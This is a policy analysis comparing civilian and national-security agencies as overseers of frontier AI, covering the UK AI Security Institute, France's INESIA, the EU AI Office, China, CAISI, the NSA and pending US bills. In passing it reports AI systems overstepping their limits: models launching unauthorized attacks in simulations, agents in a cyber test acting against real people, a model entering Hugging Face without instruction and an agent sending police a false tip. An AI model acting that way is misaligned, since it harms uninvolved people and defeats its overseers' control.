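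British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports on a letter in which the institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During those weeks, a request from Washington affected British testing more than the institute's position within the British government did.

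Narayan also promised to consider amending a cybersecurity bill to require disclosure of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the NCSC, UK AISI and the culture and digital ministry will jointly work out how to contain AI agents that run out of control.

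The AI Security Institute has no legal power, but it has money and the prime minister's attention. In June 2026 its *About* page listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The next day his office published the letter and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

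### France: a defense secretariat and an economy ministry

When France announced INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, on 31 January 2025, it gave a security body a formal share of the leadership. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer the institute together. The General Secretariat works for the prime minister, coordinates defense and security policy, and oversees the protection of state secrets.

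INESIA is a federation of four existing bodies and is not a separate legal entity. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the defense secretariat; Inria, the public institute for computer science; the national measurement and testing laboratory; and a government office of data experts that helps regulators examine digital platforms. Three of the four are civilian. The secretariat is not an intelligence service, but none of the other democracies discussed here gave a defense and security office such a formal role in steering its institute.

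### The European Union: a regulator that must leave national security alone

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. The EU could hardly have put it under a security agency, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and the Commission has no intelligence service.

The AI Act of 2024 repeats this division in Article 2. It does not affect the member states' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively," a company that sells a model to the public must still follow the Act for that product even if an intelligence agency also buys it. A system that a defense ministry commissions for itself is outside the Act, and any oversight of it depends on national law.

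Despite the exclusion, the AI Office deals with dangers that Americans would call national security. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which names four risks for them to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

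The Commission's legal powers are much stronger than those of UK AISI or CAISI. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not oblige the Commission to publish its evaluations, and it protects trade secrets, so a civilian regulator with strong powers could still tell the public very little.

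### China: several regulators and a different idea of security

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, takes the lead in approving AI services for the public. It issued the main rules on generative AI in 2023 with six other bodies, including the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services, but not their test results.

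China's industry ministry promotes the AI sector and helps write its technical standards. The police deal with AI-related crime, and the Ministry of State Security deals with espionage. In 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions formed an association to represent the country in dealings with foreign safety institutes, but it has no power over companies.

The labels "civilian" and "security" fit China poorly. The Cyberspace Administration doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission, and part of its work is protecting the party's rule, though it is neither a military body nor an intelligence service. Its assessments check whether a model produces discrimination, breaches of privacy or politically forbidden content, and a British or American tester would not regard the check for political content as a security test.

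### Six smaller programs

Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, India and Australia all have civilian AI safety institutes. Japan's is in a technology agency under the economy and industry ministry, though national-security officials take part in the committee that links it to other departments. South Korea's is in a public electronics research institute under the science ministry. Canada's belongs to the innovation and industry department, which carries out much of the research through the National Research Council and a research charity. Singapore's is a university center that works with the government's media and technology regulator. India's is a network of universities and other partners under the electronics and IT ministry. Australia's is in the industry and science department.

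None of the six institutes can block a model. South Korea has a broad AI law, in force since January 2026, but the science ministry enforces it. Much like the European law, it exempts AI that serves only defense or national security.

The table shows Britain's arrangement as of November 2026. The other rows are based on the laws and founding announcements, so they could omit a later reorganization like Britain's.

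| Body | Parent ministry | Tie to security agencies | Binding powers | Are results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office; science ministry until July 2026 | Works with the NCSC and the defense laboratory; GCHQ official as interim director, 2025–26 | None | Often, with some methods and scientific work withheld |
| INESIA (France) | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Direct: the secretariat helps steer it | None of its own | Some, including joint tests with other countries |
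| EU AI Office | European Commission | None in its chain of command; national security excluded | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines | No duty to publish evaluations |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | State and Communist Party | Issues rules jointly with the police ministry | Assessment and registration of public services | Lists of services, not test results |
| Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, India and Australia | Industry, science or digital ministries | No security agency in charge | None | Some research and joint tests |

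### Does the parent ministry predict the work?

Britain comes closest to an experiment because the same institute has had two names, two parent departments and directors from quite different backgrounds. Its public work changed little through these changes. After the move to the Cabinet Office, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had launched unauthorized attacks in simulations. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations, and later published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Its openness about that incident suggests that it was not using its new position to hide bad news.

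The experiment is weak because the institute had been under its new parent body for little more than four months by the start of December, and much of what it published came from staff and projects that predated the move. Ministers may also have chosen the new parent because they already wanted the institute to speak publicly.

In the United States, CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, yet White House officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments. The halt was not complete, because UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the following month. In both countries, publication seems to depend more on what the head of government's office wants than on which ministry houses the agency.

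The subjects an agency covers don't depend closely on its parent body either. The EU AI Office and UK AISI have very different parent bodies, but both are concerned with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The European and Chinese regulators are the ones with binding powers. Those powers reflect what legislators and party leaders wanted the regulators to do, and moving UK AISI to another ministry would not give it the power to impose fines.

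About ten cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not independent. Several countries set up their institutes with British help, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so the common preference for civilian ministries may partly be imitation. Few of the institutes have had Britain's access to unreleased models, and one that publishes little may have little to test. France is the only democracy in the table with a security office in a lead role, and that office shares the job. The table would also miss any intelligence agency that tests frontier models entirely in secret.

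## The case for security agencies in the lead

The proposal that went furthest came in spring 2026 from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, which suggested building a large center for evaluating AI models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (The Next Web, *The White House is at war with itself*). Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought this made a lot of sense because the intelligence agencies have deep expertise in cybersecurity and AI. But he didn't want them to handle all model assessment, partly because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's field. Most others who favor a larger security role also stop short of asking an intelligence agency to run everything, so the full case for security leadership has to draw on narrower claims.

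### What its supporters have said

Cairncross gave his reasons at a cybersecurity conference in September. He said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and that a country that fell behind would struggle to catch up. He added that handling AI responsibly meant "not letting it fall into the hands of people who would do us harm", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. If AI policy is mainly a race against adversaries, an agency that monitors them is an obvious choice to run it.

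Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took up the subject after financial institutions warned that advanced models could endanger critical systems, including the Federal Reserve's payment services, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). One of these services, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that in May Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" and said that he and the Federal Reserve's chair had told banks to use Anthropic's Mythos to find holes in their own defenses. He later defended Executive Order 14409 in the Senate, saying it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*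 (2026). These are reasons to take cyberattacks seriously, but they don't explain why the NSA Director should be the one to judge models.

The NSA's public argument is mostly about access. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted all the models, and he stressed how much they could now do. DiMolfetta, citing New York Times reporting, writes that the agency was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

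Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the home of the government's "real computational brains". He said "it would be insane not to" give it the most capable hacking tools, as quoted in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took a similar position in a June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He described the NSA's expertise and resources as critical and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research.

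Several analysts welcomed the order for reasons that favor security agencies. In *Rapid Reaction* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan wrote that early access gives these agencies "visibility they have long lacked". *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, collects ten reactions from the Atlantic Council, another think tank. In it, Kit Conklin praised the order's combination of voluntary access, classified tests and protection for company secrets, but he was comparing it with compulsory licensing and did not say that the NSA was a better judge than CAISI. Jen Roberts argued that measuring, before release, the limits of what models can do in an attack would give the government an intelligence advantage for both offense and defense, which applies more specifically to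 the NSA.

### The argument in premises

Put together, these claims make an argument with five premises:

1. The gravest harms that frontier AI could cause in the near term are hostile acts by states and criminals, especially cyberattacks.
2. The agencies that track those attackers can best judge how much a model adds to their reach.
3. These agencies already have secure computers, cleared staff, large budgets and people on duty around the clock.
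4. They can act on a finding by warning the operators of vulnerable systems or disrupting an attacker.
5. They can help protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from foreign theft.

There is good evidence for at least part of the first premise. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen, Council on Foreign Relations), Ferren noted that Google had documented state-aligned hackers using frontier models to automate attacks. According to Uren, Google also found state-sponsored and criminal groups using software that repeatedly creates new accounts, so they can use the best models anonymously and partly on free trials. But hostile people didn't cause everything that went wrong in 2026. A letter published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) cites an OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human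 instruction. Nobody identified the model as responsible until several days later.

The second premise is stronger than it may look, because a hacking score by itself doesn't show how much a model helps an attacker. Ransomware gangs may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to develop an attack with AI, as Ferren points out, and China already gets into poorly defended infrastructure easily. A model with a high score could help either of them very little, while a weaker model could greatly help a group that lacks one particular skill. An agency that follows these groups has a better chance of judging which models would help them, although people disagree about how much of the necessary knowledge is classified.

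Nguyen argues that AI companies see existential risk everywhere and lack the security experience to judge which risks are actionable. He thinks national-security officials also tend to see risk everywhere, because they lack the technical depth to separate new threats from familiar ones. His argument supports sharing expertise between the two more than it supports relying on the NSA's judgement alone.

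Even if all five premises are true, they only show that security agencies should be closely involved. To conclude that these agencies should lead, one must also believe that the agency with the best information should decide rather than advise. The best argument for this is speed, because the government loses time whenever one agency has to brief another and wait for an answer. The June order allows the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get access. In the Atlantic Council's collection, Raul Brens Jr. counted roughly two months between the announcement of Mythos and a unified government response. An agency with the intelligence, the testers and the authority to decide could have moved faster. Still, some of that delay came from a White House dispute over the draft order, and transferring the testers to the NSA would not have settled it.

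### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a serious flaw in remote-access software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. The software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. The AI company reports it to the government.

Engineers first have to confirm that the flaw is real, since AI tools also produce a growing number of worthless reports. Then they have to rank it against the other flaws the model found, which may number several hundred in the same week. This one might come fortieth on technical severity, but it moves to the top of the list if an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group is already looking for this software inside power companies.

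The next step is to warn the operators, but a public warning also reaches attackers. AI can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within hours, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. The agency could therefore begin by privately calling the most exposed companies and telling them to turn off a feature or watch for certain traffic. Once attacks are under way, the agency has less reason to keep quiet. In February 2026, when attackers were exploiting Cisco networking equipment, the NSA joined Australian and other agencies in publishing an alert and a guide to finding intruders.

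Intelligence also affects when to release a patch. A patch reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old software with the new. If no attacker seems to know about the flaw, the maker can spend a few weeks testing the repair and arranging for large users to install it on the first day. If attackers are already using it, releasing a rough patch immediately is probably better than spending a month polishing it. Meanwhile, the military might be able to disrupt the attackers' servers. The NSA Director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, according to written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) by Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for both jobs.

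CAISI could do much less of this alone on about $10 million a year. It could confirm some flaws, measure how easily the model finds similar ones and tell the developer. But it has no intercepts of its own, could hardly afford a round-the-clock watch on top of its testing, and has no authority to disrupt an attacker. Its parent agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws, but Sara Ann Brackett noted in the Atlantic Council's collection that the database has a historically high backlog.

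Including other civilian agencies changes the comparison. In July the government announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order called for. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. Teams from industry and government check the reported flaws, rank them and work on repairs, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse uses a platform CISA already had, as GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* explains. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the effort "a wartime footing" in the White House (2026) announcement, but a civilian department runs it. The NSA can supply intelligence to such a body without leading it.

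Gold Eagle can't force anyone to install a patch, and the NSA couldn't either. Ferren argues that finding flaws is often easier than repairing them, which school districts and water plants struggle to do. Cairncross himself said in September that AI had exposed decades of neglected basic security. Better intelligence would help such places decide which flaws to repair first, but it wouldn't give them the staff to do the work.

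The security agency in the example also has a conflict of interest. It is best able to time a patch, but because it looks for weaknesses in Chinese networks, it may want to delay the patch so that it can keep the flaw secret and use it. The example also involves a decision about only one flaw, while a lead overseer has to decide about the model that found it. CAISI's measurement of how easily the model finds other flaws may be as useful for that decision as the NSA's knowledge of who is attacking.

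### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training and can remove its safeguards. Even a rich AI company may be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service that is prepared to bribe an employee or spend months inside the company's network. A security agency may know of the service's interest before the company does. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national-security uses of AI, accordingly directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that run them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

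If a developer gives government testers the weights of an unreleased model, spies have a second place to steal them from. This is an argument for testing on classified networks, which the NSA already has. The argument is weaker if the testers use the model through the developer's own service, because then the weights never leave the company.

The threat of theft doesn't require a security agency to judge models, however. The NSA can warn a company about spies and leave the decision about its model to someone else. Guarding the weights also doesn't prevent every kind of copying. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of trying to distill American models, according to CyberScoop. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, so it doesn't require access to the weights. The developer is usually better placed than the NSA to notice it, since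 the questions arrive through customers' accounts.

### Is capacity just a matter of money?

Critics can reply that the NSA has more capacity than CAISI because Congress and successive presidents paid for it, and that they could pay for a civilian testing agency too. This is a good reply to the third premise, since Congress can fund computers, secure buildings and night shifts at a civilian agency, and its staff can hold clearances. It also answers part of the fourth, because CISA, a civilian agency, already warns operators.

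Recent budgets support the critics' argument. According to the Brennan Center, the administration largely spared the NSA the deep cuts it made at CISA. Its latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, about seventy times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. Having made these cuts, the administration can hardly present the weakness of civilian agencies as inevitable.

Supporters of security leadership have two answers. One is that funding takes time to have an effect. A new agency has to hire people, wait for their clearances and build secure facilities, while Nguyen observes that frontier models advance in months. Britain's experience weakens this answer, since UK AISI built a large technical staff in under three years. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts said in April that they relied on the institute, a civilian body, for their access to Mythos.

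Some of what security agencies do, especially intercepting foreign communications and attacking an adversary's servers, depends on legal powers that no budget can supply. If Congress gave those powers to CAISI, it would create another security agency. A civilian overseer can receive intelligence, but the agency that collected it decides what to share and how quickly. This is a strong case for guaranteeing the NSA a part in judging cyber threats, but it doesn't justify giving the NSA the final decision unless intelligence sharing proves too slow or incomplete for a civilian overseer to rely on. In the Center for a New American Security's annotated text of the order (2026), Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the think tank, accepted that the NSA had the technical capacity but saw no clear reason to put it, rather than CAISI, at the center of these determinations.

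The NSA also looks more permanent than CAISI. Congress hasn't written CAISI's present duties into law, as Transformer points out, so a future administration could remove them after years spent building up the staff. Developers can be much more confident that the NSA will still exist in ten years, though they can be less sure who will run it. The Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership in 2025 and warns that this could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate the new tests.

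## The case for civilian agencies in the lead

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, would give CAISI the main responsibility for overseeing frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. The security agencies would lend CAISI staff and data, and CAISI would have access to classified computers. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) described this as a preference for civilian agencies over the NSA, which is a fair reading, although OpenAI doesn't use the word "civilian" or name the NSA.

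Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit the most capable models for its tests before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI is one of the companies CAISI would test, so it has an obvious interest in a tester that can't stop a release.

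Other supporters don't sell AI models. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, thinks the June order should have set up a strong public standard for evaluations, since CAISI was already testing models and working with allies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make AI policy. Her point is about expertise and independence, which the NSA's career staff could also claim. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls on Congress to act and notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them, but that isn't an endorsement of the Commerce Department.

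The idea has support from both parties in Congress. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in February to write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk, and the House science committee unanimously approved another in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, has proposed a testing process led by NIST.

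### Why a civilian body

Most people who use frontier AI use it for purposes unrelated to defense, and much of what goes wrong is also unrelated to defense. For example, the Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. An agency that watches foreign adversaries has little reason to look for such failures. But harms spread across the economy support oversight by health, transport and consumer regulators as much as by CAISI. The House bill directs CAISI to measure risks, including those to national and economic security, and most of the specific duties it lists concern security.

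Supporters also expect developers and foreign governments to share more with an agency that doesn't spy or carry out attacks. A company may hesitate to show the NSA how its model breaks into networks, because the NSA does that too. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Anthropic's Mythos provides mixed evidence, since the NSA got early access to the model but GCHQ relied on UK AISI for its own early access.

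A civilian agency can also publish its methods, which lets other scientists check them, and hire people who can't get a security clearance or don't want one. OpenAI proposes special hiring powers for CAISI and temporary postings for researchers from outside government. But in 2026, civilian status didn't make CAISI open or attractive to scientists. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Paul Christiano, CAISI's best-known researcher, left around the same time as its director, Chris Fall.

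### How outsiders can challenge a decision

The strongest argument for civilian agencies is that people outside the government can contest what they do. Hickok compares AI testing with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. She accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but she objects that the June order does not provide for unclassified reports to Congress, audits by the Government Accountability Office or freedom-of-information requests.

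Four procedures matter most, and each has exceptions for security.

Notice and comment comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency making a binding rule normally publishes a draft, takes written comments from anyone and explains its final version. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down. The Act exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function, and an agency can skip the procedure for "good cause", such as an emergency. The procedure covers only general rules, so an order about one company's model wouldn't go through it.

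The Freedom of Information Act lets people sue an agency that refuses their request for records. The agency can withhold properly classified records and anything that another statute, such as the NSA's 1959 law, protects. Sometimes it can decline to confirm that a record exists. Civilian agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. The House bill on CAISI would go further and exempt any information that a developer provides for CAISI's work. Developers will probably share more with that promise, so the arguments from sharing and from openness partly conflict.

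Court review lets someone harmed by an agency's final decision ask a judge to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. The judge normally looks at the agency's own record, so the agency has to produce its reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war and decisions that a statute leaves to an agency's discretion. In other security cases, the judge may read classified evidence without showing it to the challenger. The government can also keep evidence out of the case by invoking the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1953, and sometimes that ends the case.

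Congressional committees hold hearings in public unless they vote to close them, which they may do to protect national security. A public hearing on CAISI lets outside critics testify and gives reporters official answers to check, while a closed session with the NSA does neither.

Most of these exceptions depend on the subject or the statute, so a civilian agency can use them too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from notice and comment and from ordinary review under the 1946 Act, even though the Commerce Department administers them. If the department used that law against Anthropic in June, as seems likely, challengers were left mainly with claims that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

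### One restriction, two routes

Suppose testers find that a model already on sale can take over hospital equipment, and the government wants to stop the developer from offering it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains the procedure. The NSA has no such power, so the right-hand column of the table describes a hypothetical in which Congress gives its Director one and leaves the current secrecy rules unchanged.

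| Stage | Commerce Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act | NSA Director, with a similar power |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The statute defines catastrophic risk, for example as a foreseeable risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. Anyone can comment on the rules for developers' safety plans. | The benchmark is classified. Outsiders can't comment on it. |
| First order | It lasts up to 45 days and must state its basis and what would end it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. | The developer learns of the restriction, but perhaps not the test or the evidence. |
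| Hearing | The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. | There is a hearing only if Congress provides for one. |
| Records | Anyone can request them and sue over a refusal. Trade secrets and classified parts stay closed. | The NSA can refuse under its 1959 law. |
| Court | The developer can sue in Washington and appeal. | The developer can sue, but the government may show its evidence only to the judge, or withhold it. |
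| Congress | It receives every order and a report twice a year. | The intelligence committees ask questions, mostly in closed session. |

On the Commerce route, a hospital that relies on the model could comment on the rules before any dispute arose, request the records afterwards, and ask the court to accept a brief supporting either side, though the hearing itself is for the developer. On the NSA route, the hospital might learn of the decision only when the product stopped working, and it wouldn't know which finding to dispute.

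The civilian procedure would give the developer a stated reason for a restriction and an official who has to defend it. To extend a restriction beyond 45 days, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding that the risk is imminent, and that order would expire after 90 days without a new finding. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the department could not do so by private letter. The procedure would not prevent a mistaken restriction, because an emergency order can take effect before any outsider sees it, and the restriction could last longer than the June controls on Anthropic's models.

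Congress could write the same deadlines and hearings into a law for the NSA. The Commerce Secretary could also base an order on classified evidence, and much of the left-hand column would then look like the right. Civilian leadership usefully makes openness the default, but the FRONTIER Act still had to specify most of these protections.

### The bills that would put CAISI into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would mostly make CAISI's existing role permanent and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. CAISI could sign voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the bill gives CAISI no power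 to regulate or enforce, and it bars every level of government from regulating developers on the basis of information they provide.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, about twice CAISI's present budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the $20 million limit to a House rule on spending. The text that went to the committee also let CAISI hire no more than 15 experts on special pay, and ended its legal basis five years after enactment, a period longer than CAISI has existed so far.

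The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was more ambitious. CAISI would have worked on ways to detect AI-generated content and on standards for AI in health care and agriculture. These duties fit the argument about economy-wide harms much better. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. CAISI would also have licensed the private auditors that large developers had to hire, as Cybersecurity Dive explains, although developers would not have had to follow the auditors' advice. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws for three years, and Transformer reports that it lost the support of most Democrats as a result.

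Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It keeps the auditors and adds the emergency orders, but according to the LessWrong post, it never mentions CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do the work, but the bill authorizes no money and grants no special hiring powers. It would therefore give the Commerce Department real authority over models without doing anything to secure the testers the department already has.

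None of these measures had become law by early December 2026. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, when every unfinished bill lapses. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto by President Trump without Republican votes. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, and that stricter state laws would survive under it.

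### Can Commerce oversee an industry it promotes?

The Commerce Department exists to create the conditions for economic growth, and holding back a profitable model would conflict with that purpose. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department for this reason. The department's handling of chip exports lends some support to their concern. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that it had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May. They also describe an investigation by House Democrats into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced him, which nobody has established. But the decision to allow such sales came after Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months and grown close to Trump, so a different department would have faced the same pressure from the White House.

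The NSA has a conflict of interest because it uses these models, but that doesn't excuse Commerce's. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Creating an independent testing authority would apply the same remedy to AI. Until one exists, publishing the tests is the best protection, because a department that played down a bad result would have to do so in public.

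CAISI's lack of power is a separate problem. Developers and the rest of the government can ignore its recommendations. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, considers this limit useful. Quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argues that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is how to keep the testing from becoming a licensing regime. Anthropic takes the opposite view, proposing testing modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan, contrasts that plan with Anthropic's proposal.

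Congress could give binding powers to either a civilian or a national-security agency, so the choice of agency doesn't settle this dispute. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review the models. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

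If CAISI remains advisory, its influence will depend heavily on whether customers, reporters and Congress can read its findings. OpenAI's plan would require developers to disclose them. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director only "may" publish evaluations, so a director under White House pressure could lawfully keep them all private.

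## Designs that divide the work, and the view that the choice matters little

Few people want either kind of agency to work alone, so much of the argument is about how to combine them. A civilian agency could lead and borrow testers from the security agencies. A security agency could house a civilian unit that deals with the public, or one department could be responsible for both missions. Independent assessors could also act as intermediaries between the two sides.

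These designs differ most when the agencies disagree. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on Monday, and CAISI has tested it for three weeks. The model refuses almost every dangerous request and is only slightly better at hacking than models already on sale, so CAISI considers it safe enough. Intelligence analysts object because they know of a foreign group that lacks one particular skill for attacking power grids, and the model has that skill.

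The table gives the likeliest answers to four practical questions under each design, though a statute could change any of them.

| Design | Who settles the dispute? | Who may publish? | Who sees classified results? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian lead with borrowed testers | The civilian head, then the White House if a security agency appeals | The civilian agency, except for classified parts | Its cleared staff and the borrowed testers | The civilian agency, with some salaries paid by the lenders |
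| Civilian unit inside a security agency | The head of the security agency | The unit, with the agency's approval | Most of the unit | The intelligence budget |
| Department with both missions | The department's secretary | The civilian side, after a classification review | Cleared staff on both sides | The department |
| Independent assessors | The agency that receives the assessment | That agency, or the assessors if their contract allows it | Cleared assessors and the agency | The sponsoring agency, or the developer if the assessors are private |

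### A civilian lead with borrowed testers

CAISI's TRAINS taskforce is a small version of this design, and NIST already relies on the NSA for some of its cryptography expertise. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, proposes a much larger version in its 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The proposal would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department and expand it into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

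CAISI+ would need fairly modest computing power. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, at a time when the AI company xAI had a cluster of 200,000. Protecting the computers would be harder, because some tests need the model's weights and others would use secret data on nuclear weapons. The memo therefore calls for a facility with no outside network connection that could withstand attacks by a foreign state. Such a facility takes a long time to build, so CAISI+ would begin by borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

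The director of CAISI+ would by law be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council. He or she could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the council's senior members.

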